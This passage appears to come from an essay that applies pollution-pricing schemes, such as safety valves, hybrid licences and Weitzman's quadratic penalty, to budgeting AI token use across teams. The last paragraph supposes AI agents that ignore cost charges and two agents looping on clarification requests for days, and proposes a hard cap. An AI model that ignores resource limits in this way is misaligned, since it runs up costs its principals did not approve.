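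In a quiet month, the $4 payment gives teams a reason to keep saving even though licences are plentiful. In a typical month, they use about 100 million tokens. In a busy month, a team with valuable work can exceed its allowance at $12 per million instead of stopping halfway. Goulder and Parry's *Instrument Choice in Environmental Policy* describes a similar "safety valve" for limits on greenhouse gases, in which the government sells extra permits once their price reaches a ceiling.

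Ordinary prices and caps are special cases of this scheme. If the charge and the payment are equal, every token has the same price. If the payment is zero and the charge is too high for anyone to pay, the licences work as a cap. With well-chosen numbers, the scheme can therefore do at least as well as either one alone. *Emissions Taxes and Abatement Regulation under Uncertainty* (Christiansen and Smith, 2013) credits Roberts and Spence with showing that it does better than either.

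Choosing those numbers is difficult. Kennedy, Laplante and Whittington (2010), in *Simple Pricing Schemes for Pollution Control under Asymmetric Information*, point out that the regulator generally has to know how costs vary among firms to find the best charge and payment. They also think regulators and firms avoid such schemes because of their complexity. Software could trade and bill tokens, but the company would still have to decide how much an extra million tokens was worth.

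In 1978, Weitzman proposed a scheme that needs no trading. Each firm pays a basic price, plus a penalty that grows with the square of its distance from a target. Suppose a team's basic price is $10 per million tokens, its target is 10 million tokens, and the price of further tokens rises by $2 per million for each million above the target. A team using 12 million tokens would then pay $14 per million for any more. The price rises gradually, so the team has time to wind down less important work before tokens become very expensive.

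None of these charges would stop an agent that ignores them, so a company using AI agents would also need a hard cap, set well above the cost of a normal run. If most runs cost less than $5, a $50 cap would rarely interrupt useful work, and two agents asking each other for clarification would reach it long before the eleventh day.
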